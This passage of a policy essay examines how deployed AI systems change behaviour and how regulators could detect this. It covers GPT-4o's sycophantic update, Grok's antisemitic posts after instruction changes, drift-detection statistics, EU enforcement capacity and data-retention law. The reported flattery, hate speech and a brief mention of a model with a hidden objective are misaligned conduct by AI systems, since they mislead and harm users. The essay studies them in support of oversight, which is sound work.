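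Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a regulator. An authority would have had about five days to notice the change, find a legal basis and act, and it is not obvious which law would have applied to a chatbot that flattered its users.

### Grok, 7 and 8 July 2025

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Over that weekend the company also changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

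xAI blames a later change. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the company explained that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok brought back a set of disused instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to extremism. xAI noticed that morning. X removed posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as Reuters' *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints* (2025) reports. The update had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the chatbot.

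xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing instructions and comparing the results. They identified lines that told Grok not to worry about offending people, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human. If a thread already contained hate speech, matching its tone meant producing more. Czopek puts more weight on the public instructions from the weekend. Both sets of instructions may have contributed, but only xAI could run the experiments needed to find out.

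xAI's account does not mention any retraining. A law that required checks only after a company retrained its model would therefore have missed the most notorious change in a chatbot's behaviour that year. Publishing the instructions was not enough either. In May, after someone altered Grok's prompt so that it brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised to publish its prompts and to stop staff changing them without review. The July instructions came in through other code.

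Governments responded more slowly than the company, except in Turkey. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts on 9 July for insulting the president, the country's founder and religion, not for antisemitism. Critics say Turkey often uses such laws to stifle dissent, which is a reason for caution about giving states wide powers over what chatbots say.

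The European Commission relied on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 10 July its spokesman said that X's duty covered Grok and that the Commission was in touch with the company (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments*). A technical meeting followed the next week (Kolodny, *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*). On 19 September the Commission sent X a formal request for information that included questions about the antisemitic posts. This was more than ten weeks after a fault that had lasted 16 hours. The date of the request comes from a Commission press release reproduced by IT-Online.

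In the United States, members of Congress wrote to Musk. In one letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, they asked what testing had preceded the updates, but xAI had no legal duty to reply.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok's use on X, mainly because of sexualised images of real people. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X should have submitted a special risk report before it deployed Grok functions with "a critical impact" on the platform's risks. This duty requires a platform to assess a change in advance, but it may not cover a case like July's, because even if a few lines of old instructions have a serious effect, they are hardly a new function.

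The DSA also depends on what platforms choose to report. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. On 3 December 2026, she was still waiting for the outcome of the investigation. ChatGPT was not a designated platform in April 2025, so the Commission could not have held OpenAI to the same duties.

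### How an outsider can detect a change

Someone without access to a model's weights can ask it the same questions at intervals and compare the answers. In the classic example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked the same version the same questions twice, the answers differed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other.

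That background noise determines how many questions a monitor needs. Suppose a model gives a different answer to 7% of questions when asked again, even without an update, and this month 9% of its answers differ from last month's. With 100 questions, chance alone would produce a result that high about one time in four. With 1,000 questions, it would do so about one time in a hundred.

Asking whole questionnaires gets expensive, so researchers have looked for smaller signals. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each candidate for that token. The researchers averaged these over several requests at each of two dates and calculated

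S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates and n is the number of tokens. To judge whether S is large, they mixed the results from both dates, split them at random many times and recalculated S for each split. If hardly any random split gives a gap as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

Researchers checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one endpoint this way would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 to $332 for two older methods. However, the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned them.

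A newer method needs only the text of the answer. A model gives token i a score zᵢ and picks it with probability

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied, and an update then raises one score by 0.01. At T = 1 the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At T = 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts that produce such ties by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. Repeating a tied prompt is then like tossing a coin. If ten later requests all get the same token, the model has very probably changed, because an unchanged one would do that about once in 500 attempts. They tried the method on 131 endpoints,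 at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests.

Frequent checking causes false alarms, so an hourly test with a 5% error rate would raise about 438 a year for a model that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by accumulating evidence in e-values, numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed, like the payout on a fair one-pound bet. The monitor multiplies the e-values together as they arrive. If it raises an alarm only when the product reaches 20, an unchanged model has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering one, however often the monitor checks.

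Such tests have already cast doubt on whether model versions that customers assume are fixed really stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that averaged 1.18 in May was zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. That seems too strong, because a provider can also change the software or hardware that runs a model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found shifts in a Claude model, although Anthropic says it does not update that model's weights or configuration. One measure halved while a closely related one stayed the same, so a single overall score might have hidden the change.

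The cheap tests show that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. Simply running the model on a new chip could trigger one. To detect flattery, a monitor would have to think of testing for it in advance, which OpenAI did not do. One such test would be to present a terrible business plan with great enthusiasm. The monitor would also have to test the right product. OpenAI described its change as an update to ChatGPT, and xAI's fault was in the code behind Grok's replies on X, so tests run through the companies' developer interfaces might have missed both.

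### Memory and learning from use

An auditor usually starts with a new account, but an agent with lasting memory may treat a long-standing user differently. OpenAI found that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. An outside monitor could keep several test accounts with long, realistic histories, but these accounts would cover only a few of the ways people use an agent.

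*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that agents are now in ordinary commercial use, including for writing software and running business tasks. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. This suggests that the people around an agent can affect its behaviour as much as which version is running.

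Online learning is still rare, so most of what models learn from their users reaches the public in new versions, as with the GPT-4o update. Outside testers can compare those versions, but a model's memory also changes between releases and differs from user to user.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour changes. They also note that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents or on changes in behaviour during use.

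### Which authorities may watch, and which must

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers. The European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

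The Act says the office "may" monitor compliance and "may" evaluate a model, but it does not require the office to do either, even after its panel of independent scientists has sent it an alert. The firm duties fall on companies. Those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice that most large developers have signed singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Only the last is close to what GPT-4o did, and excessive praise probably would not qualify.

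In the United States, federal testing of commercial models has depended on voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office is itself legally required to review the companies' reports. But the law is about catastrophes such as mass deaths, so neither of the 2025 incidents would have qualified. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

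Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models, but the government set it up without statutory powers, so it depends on companies for access. It has the expertise to run the outside tests described above on any publicly available model. No statute obliges it, the AI Office or the American centre to run these tests. The British transport minister will have to report on self-driving vehicles every year once that duty is in force, but no minister has a comparable duty for chatbots.

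### Assessors inside the companies

Two companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

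An assessor inside a company can learn things that no outside test would reveal. In April 2025, an assessor at OpenAI could have heard the expert testers' doubts before the update went out. Such access would help only if its agreed scope covered routine product updates as well as the most dangerous capabilities. Delays would also matter more here than in most research, because a report on the flattering version of GPT-4o published a month late would have come more than three weeks after OpenAI withdrew it.

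Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. Bank examiners work for the state, and the bank cannot end the arrangement, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) for legislation that would require frontier developers to accept evaluators inside their labs. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

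Sacks has a point, because Anthropic already hosts evaluators and would spend less than a newcomer to meet a legal requirement. But his objection applies mainly to who has to comply and who writes the rules. It is a much weaker argument against placing evaluators inside companies, particularly if the state chose and paid them and received their reports before the company could edit them.

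## What monitoring takes: staff, access, tools and money

A state that wanted to put its own examiners inside AI companies would first have to hire them and decide what they should measure. In 2025 the American standards agency NIST asked people who work with AI what makes monitoring difficult. Rao and colleagues published the answers in March 2026, and most of the difficulties they describe would affect a public authority as much as a company.

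### NIST's inquiry

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 federal staff and another for 26 outside experts. The third drew 157 people, including academics, independent evaluators and companies that host or use AI. In all, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two of the researchers sorted the workshop remarks and passages from the papers into themes.

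They ended up with six categories of monitoring, which the table applies to a welfare office's fraud score.

| Category | What the office might ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the score still pick out the requests most likely to be fraudulent? |
| Operational | Does the software score every request on time? |
| Human factors | Do caseworkers understand the score, and do they rely on it too much? |
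| Security | Can fraudsters manipulate the score? |
| Compliance | Does the office follow equality and data protection law? |
| Large-scale impacts | How does the score affect claimants as a whole? |

The report has no separate category for bias, so a check on functionality could easily miss a loss of accuracy for one group. Participants asked how to tell whether some groups suffer more harm than others, but the report puts that question under large-scale impacts, where measures are still immature.

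### What gets in the way

The most basic complaint was that monitors have no trusted standards to follow. They often don't know what to measure, how far a result may move before somebody should act, or what to do after finding an anomaly. Common tools are hard to build because each use needs its own measures. To detect drift in a hospital alarm, monitors might count missed emergencies, while for a hiring tool they might compare how often men and women reach an interview. Monitors also need correct answers to check a system's outputs against, and these often become available late or not at all.

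A monitor with good methods may still not see enough of the system, because privacy law may stop the companies that hold its activity logs from sharing them. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed. An authority that can only question a model may be in the same position.

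Suppliers also release new features faster than customers can check them. Official procedures slow monitors down. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. At their fastest pace, Cursor's developers could release more than 400 versions of Composer in three months.

Companies have little reason to monitor more than they must, because customers may not pay for it and reporting an incident may expose a company to lawsuits. Monitoring is also expensive, particularly for agents that work on long tasks, and qualified people are hard to hire. One participant warned that an organisation with too few experts may develop blind spots and become overconfident. That is a serious risk for a state, because an understaffed authority could reassure the public about systems it does not understand.

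The study shows which difficulties experienced people report and where their concerns differ from those in the literature. For instance, human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops, and security more often in the papers. The researchers did not measure how often monitoring fails, what it costs or whether better standards would help. They invited the participants in the two smaller workshops and worked from notes rather than recordings. Their literature review focused on generative AI and stopped in June 2025.

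A government therefore could not use the report to prove that monitoring is impossible, and a claimant could more easily use it to show that the authorities knew released systems need monitoring.

### Europe's new authorities

Article 70 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to give their AI authorities adequate money, staff, technology and infrastructure. The permanent staff must include people who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. States had to report on the authorities' finances and staffing, and assess whether these were adequate, by 2 August 2025, and must do so again every two years. The Act does not specify how many people or how much money would be adequate.

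States had to name their authorities by the same date, and most missed it. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found only eight of the 27 on the European Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. Each state needs a market surveillance authority and an authority to approve the outside bodies that assess some systems. In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both, 12 that had named one or had announced or proposed their choices, and six that had named none. More states have probably named authorities since then, because Germany and Poland were already preparing the necessary laws.

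The effect of a formal appointment is not always clear. The institute lists Denmark among the nine, but according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article from August, the country still had no national supervisor. The two sources may refer to different tasks under the Act.

The European Commission's *market surveillance authorities under ai act* says the Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that names no market surveillance authority. It would be harder to challenge a state that had named an authority but given it too few staff, because a judge would have to decide what counts as "adequate" staffing.

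States can also spread their experts too thinly. Cyprus gave market surveillance to a single commissioner, whereas Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies and planned a central office to coordinate them. Existing regulators know their own sectors well, but a small country can hardly provide each of 15 bodies with its own team of AI specialists.

### How many people, and at what salary

Many states are still deciding how large their authorities should be. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a German draft law proposed 100 posts for the national authority. Not all of these staff would monitor released systems, because national authorities will also have to run a help desk for companies and a scheme for testing new systems under supervision.

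If 40 of the 100 worked full-time on evaluations, and each evaluation took three people two months, they could complete 80 a year. If Germany had 2,000 high-risk systems, evaluating each one once would take 25 years. Reading figures that providers had already compiled would be much faster. If providers sent in results for each system every quarter, and an analyst spent two hours on each set, 2,000 systems would need 16,000 hours a year, the work of about ten people. But providers have no general duty to send in their results, so this method would probably require a change in the law.

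The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, below its target of 140. They included lawyers, economists and policy analysts as well as technical specialists. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice had wanted 100 people in the unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, even before the Omnibus added to the office's work.

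Pay is one reason for the shortage. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles, and leading AI companies typically pay senior experts in their European offices $241,000 to $422,000. Public bodies are unlikely to match the companies, but judging by British salaries, a government can pay much more than the AI Office does. Slow recruitment and pressure to balance nationalities have also made it harder for the office to fill posts.

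### Buying from a stronger party

Public bodies are at a disadvantage when they buy AI, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report based on interviews, consultations and more than 75 written submissions. Only a few large companies develop AI, so buyers have little choice and can become locked in to one supplier. Suppliers know far more than officials about how a product works, and officials have little time to question suppliers' claims. States are often poorly informed even about which AI systems they use.

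A public body needs to secure its monitoring rights in the contract, because before signing it can still choose another supplier. If a welfare office buys a fraud score without a right to the logs, it may have to ask for them years later, when changing supplier would be expensive. Chile has standard tender terms under which public bodies ask AI suppliers for statistical measures of fairness and an analysis of bias, and the EU proposed model clauses in 2023. Standard terms help small councils that could not negotiate their own. A council would still need somebody who can interpret the figures, which is why the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights recommends training officials. Rwanda's national AI policy already provides for such training in procurement departments.

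### What an inspector would need

Suppose an inspector hears that a council's fraud score has become harsher on older claimants since March. To investigate and put things right, the inspector would need:

1. a register of systems in use, to find out who supplied the score and what the council uses it for;
2. a version history that gives the weights, the cut-off and any underlying model for each date;
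3. the logs of past decisions, including ages and outcomes, or at least the right to run test cases through the system;
4. a reference test set, meaning cases with known correct answers, to compare February's version with April's;
5. analysts who can judge whether a difference is due to chance, the software or a change in the claimants;
6. the power to order a rollback to the earlier version while the council and its supplier look for the cause.

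Some monitoring tools already exist. The Netherlands has had a register of government algorithms since 2022, and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants public registers to cover private systems too. European market surveillance authorities can inspect premises without notice, take product samples and reverse-engineer them. They can also demand corrective action, which could presumably include restoring an earlier version of a system. That is possible only if somebody has kept the earlier version, so the law or the contract should require the supplier to keep it for a fixed period.

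The test set is harder to provide. If the supplier sees the cases, it can tune the software to pass, and if nobody updates the cases, they will soon stop resembling current claimants. For a fraud score, somebody must also investigate a random sample of requests that the model did not flag. Otherwise the set will contain mainly the kinds of fraud that the model already detects.

Monitoring software need not cost much, as the hourly tests of hosted language models show. Most of the money would go to staff who collect correct answers and work out what a change means.

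### Can a state owe more than it can do?

A government might object that a duty it cannot carry out achieves nothing. Courts cannot supply the experts that monitoring requires, and an authority that pays far less than AI companies will struggle to recruit them. An impossible duty may even do harm if officials respond by marking every system in a register "monitoring in place", because claimants might then trust systems that nobody has checked. The European Court of Human Rights partly accepts this argument, since it does not impose impossible or disproportionate burdens on states.

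However, a state often lacks capacity because it chose not to fund it. If lack of capacity were a complete excuse, the governments that had prepared least would have the weakest obligations. It makes more sense to treat building capacity as part of the duty, as Article 70 does. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights similarly requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" to realise rights such as social security. If a state blames a lack of resources for failing to meet even minimum standards, the UN committee that supervises the treaty expects it to show that it has made every effort to use what it has. A welfare ministry held to that standard might have to produce a budget, a list of posts it had advertised and a date for its first full check.

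This would not help a claimant harmed by a drifting score this year, before the ministry has hired anyone. But if the ministry cannot afford to check a fraud model, it can choose not to use one, although it may then pay more fraudulent claims. The objection that a state is unable to monitor a system is therefore weak when the state runs that system itself.

The argument that states lack the staff to monitor is stronger for private systems than for a state's own, because a state does not decide how many employers buy hiring tools. A state that is short of staff can reasonably begin with the riskiest uses and let providers do most of the measuring, but it still needs analysts to read the results.

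### Poorer states and shared monitoring

Some states could not afford even ten specialists. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights warns that people discussing AI regulation have given too little attention to conditions in the global South. It also points out that the EU's AI Act lets companies export systems that the Act bans within the EU. A country without monitors could therefore receive products that the EU considers too harmful for its own residents.

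Sharing the work would reduce the cost. National authorities in the EU can ask a panel of independent scientists for support, and Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that one central body pool the information companies already report under the AI Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body might test the general-purpose models that many countries use, but it would probably not examine one country's welfare scoring system.

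Shared tests also cannot replace local ones, because a system may work well in one country and badly in another. Most AI systems are less accurate in languages other than English. In Nigeria, a register for cash payments during the pandemic used automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account, which may have excluded people who had neither. A foreign laboratory could confirm that the software applied these criteria correctly, but somebody who knew the local population would be more likely to notice that the criteria might exclude some of the poorest people.

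A state can also outsource monitoring to private auditors. New York City, for example, requires independent bias audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions. But if the monitored company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset it. The assessors now working inside AI companies also depend on those companies for access.

Relying on other companies' computers creates a similar problem. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act does not explain how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs to test advanced models, and that using commercial cloud services could pose security risks. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop models that the office supervises. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has priority access to national supercomputers.

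If the state chose the auditors and paid them from a fee on all providers, no company could withhold payment after a bad report. The state would still need a few analysts of its own to tell a careful audit from a careless one.

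## Setting monitoring parameters when rights compete

Analysts with enough money and legal access would still have to decide what to measure, and about whom. Suppose a welfare office wants to know whether its fraud score has begun to flag more honest claimants over 60. It must set its monitoring parameters: what to record, whose requests to check, and how large a rise should trigger an alert. A more thorough setting usually protects one right but weakens another, and often both rights belong to the same claimants.

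| Parameter | A more thorough setting | What it protects | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Add age, ethnicity and health to the scores | Equality | Privacy and data protection |
| About whom | Include people the model did not flag | Equality | Privacy of people under no suspicion |
| Sampling rate | Investigate more requests at random | Equality, accurate decisions | Privacy, and social security if checks delay payment |
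| Frequency | Test weekly instead of yearly | Social security, through earlier correction | Public money, through more false alarms |
| Alarm threshold | Act on a smaller rise | Equality | Public money, if the office suspends a sound model |
| Retention | Keep records for years | Effective remedy | Data protection |
| Access | Let outside auditors see the records | Effective remedy | Privacy, trade secrets |
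| Publication | Release error rates for each group and version | Public's access to information | Trade secrets, fraud prevention, privacy in small groups |

South Wales Police faced this conflict when it deleted almost all its camera data to protect the public's privacy and then could not calculate its error rates for ethnic minorities.

### How many honest people to investigate

Suppose the score wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants over 60, and the office wants to notice if that rises to 7%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of cases it needs is roughly

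n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.05, p₁ is 0.07, and the two constants come from the normal distribution. The answer is about 820. Each case must be a request from someone over 60 whom the office has verified to be honest, whether or not the model flagged it.

The office needs about 41 months at 20 such cases a month, or about four months at 200. If honest people over 60 make 5,000 requests a month, the rise causes 100 extra wrongful flags a month. About 4,100 people would therefore be wrongly flagged over 41 months, compared with about 400 over four months.

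But the office usually has to investigate an unflagged claimant to verify that they are honest. Under the fast scheme, it would investigate about 2,400 honest people over 60 every year instead of 240, even if the score never changed. Older claimants would then face the extra scrutiny that the scheme is meant to prevent. The office could reduce this burden by paying them on time and checking its existing records afterwards.

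Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% would take about 12,000 cases, or five years at 200 a month. Somebody therefore has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, how much extra error older claimants should bear before the office is likely to notice.

### False alarms and running totals

Few officials would wait 41 months before looking at the results. But if the office tests each week's cases at the 5% level, it should expect about 2.6 false alarms a year (52 × 0.05) even if the score has not changed. Staff may soon start ignoring the alarms. A stricter weekly test would raise fewer false alarms but would also miss more real changes, especially with only five cases a week.

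Sequential tests, like the e-values used to watch hosted language models, reduce this problem by accumulating evidence. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The office keeps a running total C and updates it after each verified honest case:

C_new = max(0, C_old + step)

The total rises by ln(0.07/0.05), or about 0.336, if the model flagged the claimant, and changes by ln(0.93/0.95), or about −0.021, if it did not. The total tends to fall back to zero while the model flags 5% of honest claimants, and to climb when it flags 7%. The office investigates once the total reaches a fixed level.

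With 200 cases a month and an alarm threshold of 3.7, a false alarm occurs about once in five years, and the test detects the rise after about 750 cases on average, or just under four months. With only 20 cases a month, the office can keep false alarms equally rare by lowering the threshold to 1.8, and would then detect the rise after about 14 months on average.

This is only a partial remedy. Some rises would take much longer than average to detect, and the calculation assumes that the office knows the original 5% rate accurately. Each group needs its own total, so an office that watched ten groups would get a false alarm about every six months. A CUSUM also can't do much with very rare events, such as serious crashes in a small fleet of self-driving cars. It does help protect privacy, because the office only has to keep a single number and can delete the individual cases behind it.

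### The order to keep everyone's chats

Judges in a recent American copyright case had to make choices about data retention similar to those a monitoring scheme would require. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for its users. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered free accounts, most kinds of paid account and many customers of the developer interface. It did not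 cover enterprise and education products, or business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage.

Gizmodo's *Requiring ChatGPT to Save Chat Logs Is Not a 'Mass Surveillance Program'* reports that users objected to the order as a "nationwide mass surveillance program", but Wang disagreed. She had told OpenAI at a hearing that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

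Stein's inference raises a general problem for monitors, because surviving records are biased if people who delete their records differ from people who keep them. A monitor can deal with this without keeping everything by setting aside a random sample before deletion. In August the parties agreed that OpenAI would sample chats that users had marked for deletion, and that they would then discuss what this meant for the order, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025).

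The general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. The court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already stored, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to a list of websites. In October 2025 the company said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data. An expiry date for collection therefore does little for people whose data is already stored, unless that data expires too.

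The publishers obtained a large sample of chats after Stein upheld orders in January 2026 for OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the logs. The judges rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for relevant conversations and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

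Twenty million chats are at most 0.2% of tens of billions, but they are enough to measure how often a fault occurs. A fault that occurred once in 100,000 chats would appear about 200 times. A monitor who needs only that rate can manage with far less data than a copyright owner, who may want every instance of copying.

### European limits on keeping everyone's data

A law that permanently required companies to keep everyone's chats would probably fail in the EU. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) traces the case law back to a 2006 directive that made telecoms companies keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. These data show who contacted whom, when and from where. The CJEU annulled the directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), objecting to how it handled several of the parameters in the table. The directive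 covered people with no link to crime, did not properly limit access by the authorities, and did not vary the retention period by the type or usefulness of the data.

In 2016 the court applied similar limits to national laws. It allowed targeted retention by companies to fight serious crime, with restrictions on whose data they kept and for how long. In 2020 it accepted general retention if a state faced a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security, but only for a limited time and with review by a court or independent body.

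In 2022, the CJEU found that a German data retention law breached EU law despite its short storage periods. eucrim's *German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law* reports that the law required connection data to be stored for ten weeks and location data for four. Germany also pointed to its safeguards on access, but the CJEU held that storing data and accessing it are separate interferences with people's rights. Strict access rules therefore cannot make up for storing too much data, as the law firm Wiggin explains.

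The court became more flexible in 2024, when it allowed general retention of internet addresses to fight ordinary crime if companies kept them in "genuinely watertight separation" from other data, so that nobody could combine them into a profile. The EDPB insists that this reasoning cannot justify wider retention of traffic and location data (González Vidal and Mildebrath, *Towards new EU data retention rules*, 2026). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, thinks it can under strict conditions (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). His opinion of 3 September does not bind the judges, who were only beginning their deliberations when he delivered it.

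These cases concern phone and internet records, not AI logs. But they rest on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter, and a conversation with a chatbot can reveal much more than a list of calls. The cases are less of an obstacle to a welfare office keeping records of its own decisions, since claimants need those records if they appeal.

The AI Office's new powers could test these limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office order a company it supervises to retain all data and documents "deemed to be necessary" to assess compliance with the AI Act. If the office used this power on chat logs, an order to keep a random sample over a fixed period would be much easier to defend than an order to keep everything.

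### Sensitive data for finding bias

An office can compare error rates by age using ordinary personal data, but to compare them by ethnicity, religion or disability it needs what EU law calls special categories of data, which it protects more strongly. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added to replace an older provision, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. Deployers, and firms whose systems are not high-risk, may do so too if the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination.

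The organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must restrict reuse, control and document access, and record why it needed the data. It may not give other parties access, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The preamble treats correcting bias as a substantial public interest and gives scoring tools for public permits as an example. But the EU's data protection authorities were worried about the extension to more organisations, according to an article on Mondaq. In May 2026 the negotiators restored the strict necessity requirement, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

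These safeguards suit a single test better than ongoing monitoring. Once an office has corrected a bias against disabled claimants, it must delete the health data, and would have to collect it again to check the next version. The ban on access by other parties also makes it harder for a vendor that holds the model to work with an employer that holds the sensitive data, although they could probably exchange totals that don't identify anyone.

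Article 4a also does not require a welfare office that bought its fraud-scoring system to look for bias, because it expressly creates no such duty for deployers. That duty has to come from another source, such as equality law.

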